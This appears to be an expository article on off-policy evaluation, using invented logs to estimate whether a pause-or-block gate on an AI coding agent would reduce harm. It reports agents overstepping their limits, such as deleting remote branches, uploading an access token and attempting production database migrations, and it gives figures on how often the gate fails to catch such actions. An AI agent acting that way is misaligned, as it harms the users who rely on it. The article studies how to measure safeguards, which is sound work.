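# Can logged data show whether a more cautious agent policy is safer?

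## Judging a new policy from an old policy's records

Off-policy evaluation is a family of statistical methods for estimating how one policy would perform, using only records of decisions made under a different policy. Researchers developed it for settings where trying the new policy is a bad idea. In *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, Jiang and Li (2016) give the examples of robotics and marketing, where an untried policy can be expensive, and medicine and public policy, where a controlled experiment is often hard to run.

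AI agents, meaning language models that carry out tasks by running commands, editing files and calling other software, raise the same problem. Suppose a team has the logs of a coding agent, and someone proposes a *gate*, which checks each action before it runs and then allows it, blocks it, or pauses to ask a person. Before switching the gate on, the team wants to know whether it would reduce harm, because a gate interrupts work and may do damage of its own. The harms are mostly mundane. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, a post about the gate the AI company built for its coding agent, lists a few from an internal incident log. The agent deleted remote branches after misreading an instruction, uploaded an engineer's access token to a compute cluster, and attempted migrations against a production database.

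### Policies, sessions and outcomes

A *policy* π is a rule that gives the probability π(a | x) of each action a in each situation x. For an agent, the situation is everything it has in front of it (the user's request, the files it has read, the results of earlier commands). The *logging policy* is the one that was running when the system made the records. The *target policy* is the one being judged, here usually the more cautious one. The target policy is the agent and the gate together, since a gate alone is not a policy in this sense.

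A *session*, or trajectory, is one complete run of the agent, consisting of its situations, actions and outcome in order. Let Y be 1 if the session ends in harm and 0 otherwise. The *harm rate* of a policy is the average of Y over the sessions that the policy would produce, V(π) = E[Y]. Harm has to be defined before Y can be assigned. In one review of real sessions, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) used a severity scale from 0 to 10, on which overwriting a scratch file scores 0 and deleting rows from a production database scores 7. It counted a session as seriously harmful if the score was 7 or higher and the user had not explicitly asked for the action.

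The team wants to compare two versions of the same session, one in which the agent takes the action that the gate would have caught and one in which the gate steps in. Statisticians call the two results *potential outcomes* and write them Y(proceed) and Y(pause). The log holds only one of them, because the other never occurred. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) points out that a rule for improving outcomes depends on both quantities, which are never observable together. In bail decisions, one of the paper's cases, a judge finds out whether a defendant would return to court only by releasing that person.

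A test environment can come closer than a log to showing what would have happened under a different decision. *BLINDSPOT* (2026), a benchmark for agents that use tools over many steps, compares branches that share the same history and environment snapshot up to a chosen decision and differ only in the intervention from then on. A production log seldom includes such a snapshot, and nobody can return the people involved to the state they were in before the decision.

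### Blocked harms and prevented harms

Counting the harmful actions in old logs that the gate would have stopped does not show how much harm it would have prevented, because a session continues after a refusal. In Claude Code, the agent receives the reason for the refusal and an instruction to look for a safer path. The system stops the agent and turns to a person only after three refusals in a row or twenty in one session. Before then, the agent may find a harmless way to finish, reach the same harmful result through a different command, or leave a job half done. The old logs don't show which of these would have happened. The count also leaves out the many logged sessions in which the gate would have interrupted something harmless.

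Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, measured how large the gap can be. They trained a small critic model to predict, partway through a task, that an agent was going to fail. On held-out tasks, the critic had an AUROC of 0.94 (guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1). When it predicted failure, the system either undid the agent's last action and let it try again, or kept the action and added a warning. On HotPotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts, one agent's success rate fell from 64% to 38.5% in the best variant. Two other agents lost little or nothing.

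Vasudev and colleagues then asked what a perfect critic would achieve by intervening only in runs that fail when left alone. The shortcut would credit such a critic with preventing every failure, which for the agent built on Qwen-3-8B means 43 runs in 100. The actual gain was 7.7 points. For the other two agents, it was 4.7 points out of roughly 30 and 4 out of 36. These failures are wrong answers rather than harms, and undoing a step is a crude remedy, so the proportions may not hold for a gate on destructive commands. The method of comparing how runs end with and without the intervention does still apply. A run that fails alone but succeeds with help is a recovery, and one that succeeds alone but fails with help is a disruption. The net effect on success is recoveries minus disruptions, neither of which can be calculated from a count of predicted failures.

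Scores of how well a gate recognises danger have the same limit. Anthropic found that its gate missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped, and wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. These figures are useful, but they describe single actions and don't show how the sessions would have ended. *StepGuard* (2026) measures accuracy and outcomes separately. It scores guard models for accuracy on recorded sessions, then places each guard inside a running agent to measure safety and ordinary task performance. Running the gate measures harm directly. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) tested agents that damage correct work after a false accusation of error. A gate that withheld destructive commands until the agent cited evidence or the user confirmed a second time cut what the paper calls over-correction by about 72%. The team with only its logs has to estimate such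 a figure without running anything.

### Three forms of caution

How much logs can help depends on the form the caution takes. *BLINDSPOT* lists nine possible responses to a risky request, ranging from allowing it, to warning or narrowing its scope, to blocking it or escalating to a human. Three broad forms of caution matter when judging a policy from old records.

The mildest way to make an agent's policy more cautious is to have it take a safe action every time instead of only sometimes. For example, some coding agents list the files that match a pattern before deleting them, but only in some sessions. A more cautious policy would always list them first. The logs already contain many examples of this cautious action and what followed, so an analyst can give those records more weight.

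Pausing to ask a person is a bigger change, because the effect then depends on that person's answer. By Anthropic's count, Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. The company also commissioned an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, in which the text of one prompt per session was changed to a plainly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. So the agent may well pause and then take the same action a few seconds later. Liu and colleagues mention a similar problem in social services, where a large pilot study randomised caseworkers' access to a tool that recommended employment programmes, but the caseworkers largely ignored it. The logs can provide evidence about pauses only if the old policy sometimes asked.

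When a gate blocks an action, the agent has to carry on from a refusal. If the old policy had no gate, its recorded sessions contain no refusals, so they can't show what an agent does after one. Real gates mix blocking with asking a person. The one in Claude Code, for example, blocks first and asks a person only when the agent keeps getting blocked.

### What any estimate has to assume

An estimate of the target policy's harm rate from another policy's records needs three conditions: the logs must contain the actions in question, no unrecorded reason may lie behind who got which action, and the world must otherwise stay the same when the policy changes. *Causal Inference* (2024), a standard textbook, calls them positivity, exchangeability and consistency. The probability of a session shows where each one enters:

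P(session) = p(x₁) × π(a₁ | x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁, a₁) × π(a₂ | x₂) × …

Each π factor describes a choice by the policy, and each p factor describes something the environment determines: the task, a command's output, or the user's next message. Each situation x includes everything that came before it. Records of one policy can help evaluate another because switching policies should change only the π factors.

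*Support*, also called overlap, is the condition that the logging policy had some chance of taking every action the target policy may take. Wherever the target policy's π(a | x) is above zero, the logging policy's must be too. *Generative Policy Improvement from Observational Data* (2026) imposes the same condition where an action is a whole text written by a language model, which makes it hard to meet because there are so many possible texts. If the logging policy never takes the cautious action, collecting more records from it does not help.

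A *confounder* is something that influenced both the logged action and the outcome, and the estimate is reliable only if every confounder was recorded. In medicine, for example, the data must capture all the information that clinicians use to make treatment decisions (Taufiq, 2024, *Uncertainty Quantification and Causal Considerations for Off-Policy Decision Making*). For decisions in sequence, the requirement applies at each step, given the recorded history up to that point (*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, 2026). An agent's own choices can meet it fairly easily, because a log can store the full context the model acts on. It is harder to meet for people's choices, such as whether to approve actions manually. Among Claude Code sessions that a safety pipeline had selected for review, Anthropic found serious unrequested harm in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4%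 of those with the automatic gate. The result is encouraging for the gate, but the comparison wasn't randomised, and if people kept manual approval for their riskier work, that explains some of the difference.

The remaining condition is that changing the policy does not otherwise change the environment. Douglas, Persson and Provost (2026), in *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation*, consider this reasonable for a home page that shows each user one recommendation, but doubtful for social platforms, where users affect one another. The condition can also fail because people adapt. Vo, Reddy and colleagues (2026) argue in *Off-Policy Evaluation with Strategic Agents via Local Disclosure* that when a bank changes its lending rule, customers may alter their finances to qualify, so the old records describe the wrong population. Similarly, users who trust a gate may hand agents larger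 or riskier jobs than the logs contain. Anthropic reports that business customers who adopted its gate ship about 25% more pull requests (proposed code changes), and that tasks run longer without interruption.

A subtler way to break this condition is to let one name cover several different actions. NHS England's *Common Assumptions in Causal Inference Methodology* gives the example of a paracetamol study in which some participants take a dose a week and others a dose a day. The same objection applies to "pause and ask". The paid testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% once they had seen fifty or more prompts. Records from a time when pauses were rare may therefore make a policy that pauses constantly look safer than it is.

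An analyst can check support against the logs if they include the probabilities with which the old policy acted. To establish the other two conditions, the analyst also needs to know how the system chose its actions and how people are likely to respond.

### Two logs of one agent

In an invented example, a coding agent has run for 100,000 sessions, and 200 of them ended in harm, a harm rate of 0.2%. The proposed gate pauses to ask a person before certain commands. It would have stepped in during 3,000 of the logged sessions, each time before any harm had occurred. These are the *flagged sessions*, the only ones in which the old and new policies act differently. Of the other 97,000 sessions, 80 ended in harm that the gate would not have prevented. Flagging 3% of sessions is modest compared with the payroll company Gusto, where about 10% of sessions include a refusal by Claude Code's gate.

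The team might have either of two logs. In log A, the agent never paused, and 120 of the 3,000 flagged sessions ended in harm. In log B, the agent paused at random in 5% of the flagged sessions. Harm occurred in 3 of the 150 sessions where it paused and in 117 of the 2,850 where it didn't.

| Sessions | Number | Harms | Harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log A, flagged, ran on | 3,000 | 120 | 4.0% |
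| Log A, flagged, paused | 0 | none recorded | unknown |
| Log B, flagged, ran on | 2,850 | 117 | 4.1% |
| Log B, flagged, paused | 150 | 3 | 2.0% |
| Either log, not flagged | 97,000 | 80 | 0.08% |

Both logs have the same totals, so they can't be distinguished by their overall harm rate. Applying the shortcut to log A would lead to the conclusion that the gate prevents 120 of the 200 harms, or 60%. But log A contains no session in which the agent paused, so it lacks support where the two policies differ. The gate would also have interrupted 2,880 flagged sessions in log A that ended without harm.

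Log B has support because the agent had a 5% chance of pausing and a 95% chance of going ahead in each flagged session. Chance alone decided which sessions got a pause, so the pauses can't have gone to safer sessions for some hidden reason. But people who saw a pause in one flagged session out of twenty might answer less carefully if they saw one in all of them, and log B can't show whether they would.

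## Importance sampling: reweighting the logged outcomes

Because the agent in log B paused at random in 5% of the flagged sessions, the paused sessions are a representative sample of the flagged ones, and each can stand in for twenty. Importance sampling generalizes this idea. It weights each record by how much more or less often the target policy would have taken the logged action than the logging policy did, then averages the weighted outcomes. Survey statisticians correct for unequal sampling in the same way, and much of the literature calls the method inverse propensity scoring.

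### The estimator for one decision

Suppose that only one decision in each session matters. Write π₀ for the logging policy and π for the target policy. The *propensity* of a logged action is π₀(a | x), the probability with which the logging policy took it. Its *importance weight* is

w = π(a | x) / π₀(a | x)

and the estimated harm rate is the average of weight times outcome over all n records:

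V̂(π) = (1/n) × Σ wᵢYᵢ

The proof is short. Let m(x, a) be the average outcome when the agent takes action a in situation x. In that situation, the target policy's harm rate is the sum of π(a | x) m(x, a) over the possible actions. Multiplying and dividing each term by the propensity gives

Σ π(a | x) m(x, a) = Σ π₀(a | x) × [π(a | x) / π₀(a | x)] × m(x, a)

The right-hand side is the average of w × Y among the sessions that the logging policy produces in that situation. Averaging over situations gives V(π). The estimator is therefore unbiased, which means its errors would average to zero if the logging were repeated many times. It also converges on the true value as the log grows.

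The division is only possible where the propensity is above zero. An action that the logging policy never takes has no records, so its term is missing from the estimate. Because harm is never negative, the estimate is then too low. For log A, the formula gives the always-pause policy 80 harms per 100,000 sessions, as though pausing prevented every harm in the flagged sessions. The problem is visible in the weights, which should average 1 but average 0.97 in log A.

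The proof also assumes that m(x, a) is the same for both policies, which may be false if there are hidden confounders. Because the propensity is in the denominator, errors in small propensities can greatly change the estimate. If the agent paused 2% of the time before some commands but the analyst enters 5%, each harm after those pauses counts 20 times when it should count 50 times.

A team has to choose the target policy before looking at the outcomes. Jiang and Li warn that the estimate is no longer unbiased if the same records were used to design the policy, and they suggest splitting the data. A team breaks this rule if it writes its list of risky commands by studying the sessions that ended badly, and then evaluates the gate on those sessions. Automatic tuning makes the problem worse, because a search for the policy with the lowest estimated harm can select one that rarely takes the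 logged actions, and harms with weights near zero hardly count. This is known as propensity overfitting. In *The Self-Normalized Estimator for Counterfactual Learning*, Swaminathan and Joachims (2015) propose a different estimator to avoid it.

### The estimate from log B

In log B, a paused session gets a weight of 1/0.05 = 20 under the always-pause policy, and a flagged session that continued gets zero. Under a policy that never pauses, flagged sessions that continued get a weight of 1/0.95, or about 1.05. Unflagged sessions keep a weight of 1 under both policies.

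| Sessions in log B | Number | Harms | Weight if always pausing | Weight if never pausing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged, paused | 150 | 3 | 20 | 0 |
| Flagged, ran on | 2,850 | 117 | 0 | 1.05 |
| Not flagged | 97,000 | 80 | 1 | 1 |
| Weighted harms per 100,000 | | | 140 | 203 |

The estimate for always pausing is 80 + 3 × 20 = 140 harms per 100,000 sessions, roughly 31% below the estimate of about 203 for never pausing. This reduction is about half of the 60% that the shortcut of counting flagged harms gave. But 60 of the 140 estimated harms come from three sessions. Each further harm among the paused sessions would have added 20 to the estimate, so with seven such harms instead of three, always pausing would have looked worse than never pausing.

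Analysts usually check for this kind of fragility with the *effective sample size*, the number of equally weighted records that would carry about as much information as the weighted ones:

ESS = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²

For the always-pause policy, the weights add up to 100,000 and their squares to 157,000, which gives an effective sample size of about 64,000. This figure is misleading because nearly all of it comes from unflagged sessions, which contain no information about pausing. For the flagged sessions alone, the same formula gives 150.

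The formula goes wrong because it uses only the weights, not the outcomes. *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling* (2015) traces the problem to an approximation that leaves out the quantity being estimated, and warns that this can introduce a substantial error. In *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size*, Elvira, Martino and Robert (2018) find so many assumptions in the derivation that they doubt the formula is a reasonable approximation. For log B, 64,000 ordinary sessions with a harm rate of 0.14% would give a standard error of about 15 harms per 100,000, but the actual standard error, calculated from the weighted outcomes, is about 36.

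With only three harms, even a standard error is unreliable, and an exact binomial interval is better. It contains the harm rates under which a result as extreme as 3 in 150 would not be too surprising. The 95% interval runs from about 0.4% to 5.7%, which easily includes the 4.1% harm rate of flagged sessions that ran on. Scaled up to 3,000 flagged sessions and added to the 80 other harms, this gives a range of about 90 to 250 harms per 100,000 sessions. If pausing had no effect, an average of 6 of the 120 flagged harms would have fallen in the paused sessions, and 3 or fewer would have done so about one time in seven. So log B gives a fair estimate of the effect of pausing, but only weak evidence that pausing helps.

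Analysts sometimes have to estimate the propensities too. In *Case-based off-policy policy evaluation using prototype learning*, Matsson and Johansson (2021) used hospital records of patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, to evaluate two alternatives to the physicians' treatment decisions. One was the AI Clinician, a policy learned by computer from such records, and the other never gave patients intravenous fluids or vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure). Nobody knew the probabilities behind the physicians' choices, so Matsson and Johansson estimated them with several standard models. With importance sampling, both alternatives scored higher than the physicians, and the policy of withholding both treatments did especially well.

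Matsson and Johansson regard that result as plainly unbelievable, and they explain why the usual checks may miss such an error. When the target policy takes an action that physicians almost never took in the same situation, the data contain almost no records of that action there, so an analyst sees no strange weights. They propose describing the physicians' policy through a small number of real patient histories, which a doctor can inspect to see where the two policies differ.

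### Less variance for some bias

Chance will rarely pause exactly 5% of the flagged sessions. If it had paused 165 of them, which would not be unusual, their weights would have added up to 3,300 although there are only 3,000 flagged sessions. The plain estimate would then overstate the harm after pauses by 10% on average. The *self-normalised* estimator, also known as weighted importance sampling, corrects this by dividing by the sum of the weights instead of the number of records:

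V̂(π) = Σ wᵢYᵢ / Σ wᵢ

For the flagged sessions of log B, this corrected estimate is the harm rate among the paused sessions, 2%. Unlike the plain estimate, it can never exceed 100%. The correction has to be made within the flagged sessions, because the weights over the whole log would add up to 100,300, and dividing by that total would remove only a tiny part of the 10% error.

Dividing by the sum of the weights introduces some bias. With a single record, the weight cancels and the estimate is Y whatever the target policy is, so on average it gives the logging policy's harm rate. The bias shrinks as the log grows. Precup, Sutton and Singh (2000) explain in *Eligibility Traces for Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* that the estimate is more stable because a very large weight appears in the denominator as well as the numerator, which dampens its effect.

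An alternative is to subtract a fixed number b from every outcome before weighting and add it back afterwards, so that the estimate is b plus the average of w × (Y − b). Because the weights have an expected value of 1, the estimate stays unbiased for any b chosen in advance, and a good choice of b reduces the variance. *Optimal Baseline Corrections for Off-Policy Contextual Bandits* (2024) classes this as an additive correction and self-normalisation as a multiplicative one, and *Additive Control Variates Dominate Self-Normalisation* (2026) favours the additive correction. Replacing the constant b with a separate prediction for each record leads to the doubly robust estimators.

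Many analysts also *clip* the weights, replacing any weight above a cap with the cap itself. Clipping keeps a few records from dominating the estimate, but it introduces a bias that does not shrink with more data unless the cap rises too. Clipping a plain estimate of harm makes rarely logged actions look safer than they are, and in log B the rarely logged action is pausing, the cautious one. With a cap of 10, the three harmful paused sessions would count for 30 harms instead of 60, and the estimate for always pausing would drop from 140 to 110.

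An analyst can reverse the direction of the error by estimating the share of sessions *without* harm and subtracting it from one. With the same cap of 10, this gives 1,610 harms per 100,000, which overstates the harm by far too much to be useful. Aouali (2026), in *On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces*, studies exponential smoothing, which shrinks large weights gradually instead of capping them. This method still accepts some bias to reduce variance, and no adjustment to the weights can add relevant sessions to a log that contains only 150.

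### Sessions with many decisions

When a session contains several decisions, its weight is the ratio of its probability under the target policy to its probability under the logging policy. The environment's factors are the same in both and cancel, leaving a product of one ratio per step:

w = [π(a₁ | x₁) / π₀(a₁ | x₁)] × [π(a₂ | x₂) / π₀(a₂ | x₂)] × …

The analyst therefore needs no model of how the environment behaves. The ratio is 1 at any step where the two policies agree, so only the flagged steps can change the weight when the analyst evaluates a gate.

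Multiplying the ratios makes the weights extremely uneven. Chen, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Trajectory Density Ratios under Weak Support*, give the formula for the simplest case, in which the steps are independent and alike. If r is the ratio at one step, then after T steps

E[w²] = (E[r²])ᵀ

Suppose an agent lists the matching files before half of its deletions, and a more cautious policy would do so before about 66% of them. The squared ratio at one such step averages about 1.1, so after 100 such steps the squared weight averages 1.1¹⁰⁰, or about 13,800. Because the weights average 1, the effective sample size is roughly the number of sessions divided by that figure, or about seven for 100,000 sessions. The effective sample size calculated from an actual log may well be misleadingly high, because the log probably lacks the few sessions with enormous weights.

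Rare pauses cause the same problem much sooner. Log B assumes one flagged step per session. If each flagged session had three, with an independent 5% chance of pausing at each, a session that paused all three times would get a weight of 20³ = 8,000. Only one flagged session in 8,000 would do so. With 3,000 flagged sessions, there would be about a 69% chance that none did, and the estimate would then be zero harms from those sessions. If one did and it ended in harm, the estimate would be 8,000 harms from 3,000 sessions. These estimates are correct on average, but they vary too much for a team to act on.

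Some of this noise is avoidable. The probability that an agent deletes a database at step 12 cannot depend on what it decides at step 40. Precup and colleagues therefore weight each step's outcome only by the ratios up to that step. They call this *per-decision* importance sampling. It remains unbiased because any later ratio averages exactly 1 under the logging policy:

Σ π₀(a | x) × [π(a | x) / π₀(a | x)] = Σ π(a | x) = 1

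Multiplying by the ratios for steps after the harm therefore adds noise without changing the expected result. To leave those ratios out, the team has to record when the harm occurred. If it only labels whole sessions as harmful or harmless, it has to weight each harm by the ratios for every step in the session.

Per-decision weighting helps less reliably than one would expect from this argument. Precup and colleagues tested the estimators on 100 randomly generated decision problems, each with 100 states and two actions per state. The target policy chose one action 80% of the time. The logging policy chose that action half the time in one set of tests and 20% of the time in the other. Plain importance sampling was noisy and slow to converge, while the self-normalised version did much better. Per-decision weighting was fairly efficient in the long run when the logging policy chose evenly, but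 slow when the two policies disagreed strongly. To their surprise, combining it with self-normalisation gave fairly poor results in both settings. Jiang and Li, however, say that researchers consider a self-normalised step-by-step estimator the most practical of the family. Their version normalises separately at each time step, which may explain some of the disagreement.

### Weighting situations instead of sessions

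Liu, Tang and colleagues (2018), in *Breaking the Curse of Horizon*, found a way to avoid the product altogether in some problems. They reweight single steps instead of whole sessions. Let d(x) be the share of time that a policy spends in situation x over the long run. A logged step then gets the weight

[d_π(x) / d_π₀(x)] × [π(a | x) / π₀(a | x)]

The left-hand ratio measures how much more often this situation would arise under the target policy than under the logging policy, and the right-hand ratio is the usual one for the action. Neither ratio grows with the length of the session.

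Their example is an agent that moves one place at a time around a circle of states. Suppose the logging policy moves clockwise 60% of the time and the target policy moves anticlockwise 60% of the time. The squared weight of a 100-step session then averages about 5 million. But because the circle is symmetrical, both policies spend the same share of time in every state. The situation ratio is therefore 1 everywhere, and the squared weight of a single step averages only about 1.17.

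In realistic problems, the analyst has to learn the situation ratio from the log. The correct ratio satisfies a balance condition, which requires the weighted flow of logged steps into each situation to match that situation's weight. The analyst adjusts the ratio to reduce violations of this condition, while adjusting a competing function to detect the violations that remain.

This works only if the description of a situation contains everything that affects what happens next, the environment follows the same rules at every step, and the logging policy reaches every situation that the target policy reaches. In *Efficiently Breaking the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation*, Kallus and Uehara (2019) show that if these conditions hold and the process also settles into a steady long-run pattern, even one sufficiently long record can be enough to evaluate a very different policy. They also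 show that without the first two conditions, evaluation over unlimited horizons is feasible in general only when the two policies are sufficiently similar.

Coding agents fit these conditions poorly. For them, x is the full history of the session, which almost never repeats. The ratio of how often the two policies reach x is then the product of all the earlier action ratios, so the original problem returns. A shorter summary of the session might repeat, but someone would have to show that it leaves out nothing important. The method also estimates a long-run average per step, whereas a harm rate is the probability that a finite session ever reaches a harmful event. According to Chen and colleagues, estimating such a probability can't entirely avoid the product of ratios.

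### Choosing the action for a language-model agent

If the action is the text a language model writes, its propensity is tiny. A passage of 200 tokens (the word fragments a model produces one at a time) has a total probability below one in a billion if each token has a probability of 0.9. Small errors also multiply across tokens, so if each token's recalculated probability is off by 1% in the same direction, the weight is wrong by a factor of about seven.

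Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, tested this on chat models using 4,961 prompts. They calculated propensities by feeding each response back through the model and combining the probabilities of its tokens. As a check, they included a clone of the logging policy. Its weights should all have been 1, giving an effective sample size of 100% of the records, but the measured effective sample size was 26%.

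They then stabilised the weights, which raised the effective sample size from below 1% to above 80%. Even so, the estimates ranked pairs of policies correctly only 47% of the time, which is about chance. They attribute this to the logs covering the wrong responses. For policies that differed meaningfully from the logging policy, only 19% to 49% of the logged responses were typical of what the target policy would write. Generating fresh responses and scoring them with a calibrated automatic judge gave the right order 94% of the time. This approach makes sense for chat, where new responses are easy to generate, but it is much less attractive when the response is a command that might delete something.

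Importance sampling is also harder for agents because their sessions are long. In *The Replay Gap*, Gonuguntla (2026) ran coding agents for up to 50 steps and sometimes handed a session to a different model partway through. After an early handover, the next command differed from the original in about three-quarters of cases, so the ratios move far from 1 immediately. Setting the temperature to 0, which makes a model always pick its most probable token, does not produce clean propensities either. In principle, it makes the policy deterministic and so removes support. In practice, one of the two models diverged from its own earlier run in more than 90% of cases when restarted from the same point with the same settings. This randomness comes from how the model is served, and nobody knows its probabilities.

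For a gate, the team can avoid most of this by defining the action as the gate's decision (proceed or pause) and treating the agent's proposed command as part of the situation. The same agent writes the command under both policies, so the probability of its text appears in both the numerator and the denominator of the weight and cancels. That leaves the 5% chance of pausing, which the team set itself and can log exactly. Landesberg and Narayan also expect importance sampling to remain workable for narrow decisions such as which tool to use. Xie and He (2026), in *Quotient DAGs for Off-Policy Evaluation*, apply a related principle to recommendation lists. If the outcome depends on which items are in a list but not on the order in which the system chose them, weighting by the order only adds variance, so they merge histories that differ only in that order.

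*Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (Ozolcer and Bae, 2025) applies importance sampling to a deployed agent, using coarse actions. Ozolcer and Bae classified the health coach's replies only by which tool it used, if any, and whether its style was concise or detailed, which gave eight possible actions. The system hadn't logged propensities, so they estimated them with fitted classifiers. They self-normalised the weights for part of the analysis and clipped them at 50, which affected no more than 0.29% of them. On their combined measure of value, a policy of always using a tool scored 0.304, with a 95% interval from 0.001 to 0.524. The pilot had only seven users and 280 rated turns. Ozolcer and Bae treat each turn as a separate decision and do not claim to have estimated the value of a policy over whole conversations.

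Defining the action as the gate's decision works only if the agent itself stays the same. If the proposed caution comes from a new model or a rewritten system prompt, the probability of nearly every text changes, and these probabilities no longer cancel in the importance ratio. The old records may also come from several models or settings with unknown propensities, as *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) assumes. Some recent methods therefore avoid these ratios. *OTROPE* (2026) uses optimal transport, which matches one distribution to another, because estimating the logging policy is resource-intensive and the estimate may be wrong. The diffusion paper trains a model of the environment and runs the new policy inside it, so any errors in that model carry over into the estimated harm rate.

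## Outcome models and doubly robust estimators

An analyst can predict outcomes missing from the log instead of reweighting the recorded ones. The *direct method* does this with an *outcome model*, a function m̂(x, a) that predicts the probability of harm when the agent takes action a in situation x. A *doubly robust* estimator starts with the same predictions, then corrects them using the logged outcomes and importance weights.

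### Predicting the outcomes

The analyst first fits m̂ to the logged situations, actions and outcomes, using any standard regression or classification method. For every logged situation, the analyst then predicts the harm rate for each action that the target policy might take, and averages the predictions:

V̂(π) = (1/n) × Σᵢ Σₐ π(a | xᵢ) m̂(xᵢ, a)

The formula contains no propensities, so it never divides by a small number, and its estimates vary much less from log to log than those of importance sampling. However, the estimates can be biased. If the chosen kind of model can't represent the true pattern, more data will not remove the bias, and Jiang and Li point out that its size is generally hard to determine from the data.

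In log B, only 150 flagged sessions contain a pause. Many fitting methods pull the prediction for such a small group towards the pattern in the rest of the data, so a model might predict 3% harm after a pause, between the 2% seen in flagged sessions with a pause and the 4.1% in those without one. At 3%, the 3,000 flagged sessions would produce 90 harms. Adding the 80 harms in unflagged sessions gives a direct estimate of 170 harms per 100,000 sessions for always pausing, compared with 140 from importance sampling. The direct estimate could still be the more accurate of the two, since the 95% interval for the harm rate after a pause ran from 0.4% to 5.7%.

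### Correcting the predictions

At a 3% harm rate, the model predicts 4.5 harms among the 150 paused sessions, but there were 3, so it overpredicted by 1.5. Each paused session represents 20 flagged ones, so the correction is 20 × (3 − 4.5) = −30. The doubly robust estimate for the flagged sessions is 90 − 30 = 60 harms.

In general, the estimator adds a weighted *residual*, the difference between the actual and predicted outcome, to each prediction:

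V̂(π) = (1/n) × Σᵢ { Σₐ π(a | xᵢ) m̂(xᵢ, a) + wᵢ [Yᵢ − m̂(xᵢ, aᵢ)] }

Importance sampling also gave 60 harms for the flagged sessions. The two estimates agree because the model makes the same prediction for every flagged session and the weights of the paused ones add up to exactly 3,000. The prediction therefore cancels out, whatever its value.

A model helps when it distinguishes between sessions. Suppose 600 of the flagged sessions involve a production database and 8% of these end in harm after a pause, compared with 0.5% of the other 2,400. Always pausing would then lead to 60 harms on average. Random pausing should select about 30 of the database sessions and 120 of the others, but it might select 40 and 110. Importance sampling would then give an average estimate of 75 harms, because it scales up the paused sessions without adjusting for the surplus of database sessions. A model with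 both rates right would predict 3.75 harms among these paused sessions, which is also the average number that would occur. The correction would therefore average zero, and the estimate would still average 60.

The gain is small for rare harms. In this example, even a perfect model would reduce the standard error for the flagged sessions by about 3%, from 34.6 harms to 33.5. Most of the noise comes from whether two, three or five of the paused sessions happen to end badly, and knowing the correct probabilities does not remove it. Jiang and Li show that, in general, a good model removes the variance due to the random choice of actions but not the variance due to random outcomes.

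### Why one correct part is enough

Let π̂₀ be the propensity that the analyst uses, which may differ from the true π₀. In a given situation x, the doubly robust estimate has the average value

Σ π(a | x) m̂(x, a) + Σ π(a | x) × [π₀(a | x) / π̂₀(a | x)] × [m(x, a) − m̂(x, a)]

where both sums run over the possible actions and m is the true harm rate. If the propensities are right, the ratio in the second sum is 1. The m̂ terms then cancel and leave Σ π(a | x) m(x, a), the target policy's harm rate. If the model is right, m − m̂ is zero, so the second sum disappears and the first is already the correct answer. The estimator therefore gives the right answer on average if *either* part is right.

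Subtracting the true harm rate shows what happens in between:

error = Σ π(a | x) × [π₀(a | x) / π̂₀(a | x) − 1] × [m(x, a) − m̂(x, a)]

The two errors multiply, so the estimate can be fairly accurate when both are small. Suppose the agent paused in 4% of the flagged sessions but the analyst assumed 5%, and the true harm rate after a pause was 2% but the model predicted 3%. If the correct total is 60 harms, importance sampling would give 48 on average, the direct method 90, and the doubly robust estimator 66.

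The proof assumes the analyst fitted the model on other data. A model fitted to the same three harms tends to leave residuals that are too small, so the correction misses part of the error. Jiang and Li's remedy is again to split the log, fitting the model on one part and applying the formula to the other. Swapping the parts and averaging the two results lets every session contribute to the estimate. In log B, however, each half would contain only one or two harms after a pause, which is very little to fit a model on.

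In log B, the team knows the propensities, so the estimate is unbiased even if the outcome model is poor, and the model affects only the variance. Double robustness matters more in cases like the sepsis records, where the analysts had to estimate how physicians chose treatments, because an accurate outcome model can make up for errors in those estimates.

### What the correction leaves untouched

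When both the outcome model and the assumed pause rate are badly wrong, the correction can make the estimate worse. If the agent had paused in 15% of the flagged sessions and the analyst still used 5%, there would be about 450 paused sessions, with 9 harms instead of the 13.5 the model predicted. The correction would be 20 × (9 − 13.5) = −90, and the estimate would fall from 90 to zero. The true value is 60, so the corrected estimate would be twice as far off as the uncorrected one.

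A doubly robust estimator can't make up for missing support. No flagged session in log A contains a pause, so under the always-pause policy these sessions all have zero weight and the correction is zero. The estimate for them is then just the outcome model's prediction. One model might predict 1% harm after a pause and another 5%, giving 30 harms or 150, and both could fit log A equally well. The name "doubly robust" may make such an estimate look better founded than it is. The correction can also be zero by chance, when support exists but a small log contains no matching action.

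Hidden confounders affect both the propensities and the outcome model. Suppose people chose which sessions to pause and picked the safer ones for reasons that nobody recorded. Even if the propensities matched the recorded frequencies and the outcome model fit the recorded harms perfectly, the estimate would make pausing look too safe, because both parts of the estimator rely on the same incomplete description of the sessions.

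### Predictions over a whole session

When a session contains several decisions, the harm after one action depends on what the agent does next. The analyst therefore needs a prediction Q(x, a), the probability of harm from this point on if the agent takes action a in situation x and follows the target policy afterwards. *Fitted Q evaluation* learns this function in rounds. It starts with Q̂ = 0 and repeatedly fits Q̂ to a new target for every logged step:

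target at step t = Yₜ + Σₐ π(a | xₜ₊₁) Q̂(xₜ₊₁, a)

Here Yₜ is 1 if the harm occurs at step t, and the session counts as over once it does. The first round estimates the chance of immediate harm, the second estimates the chance of harm within two steps, and so on.

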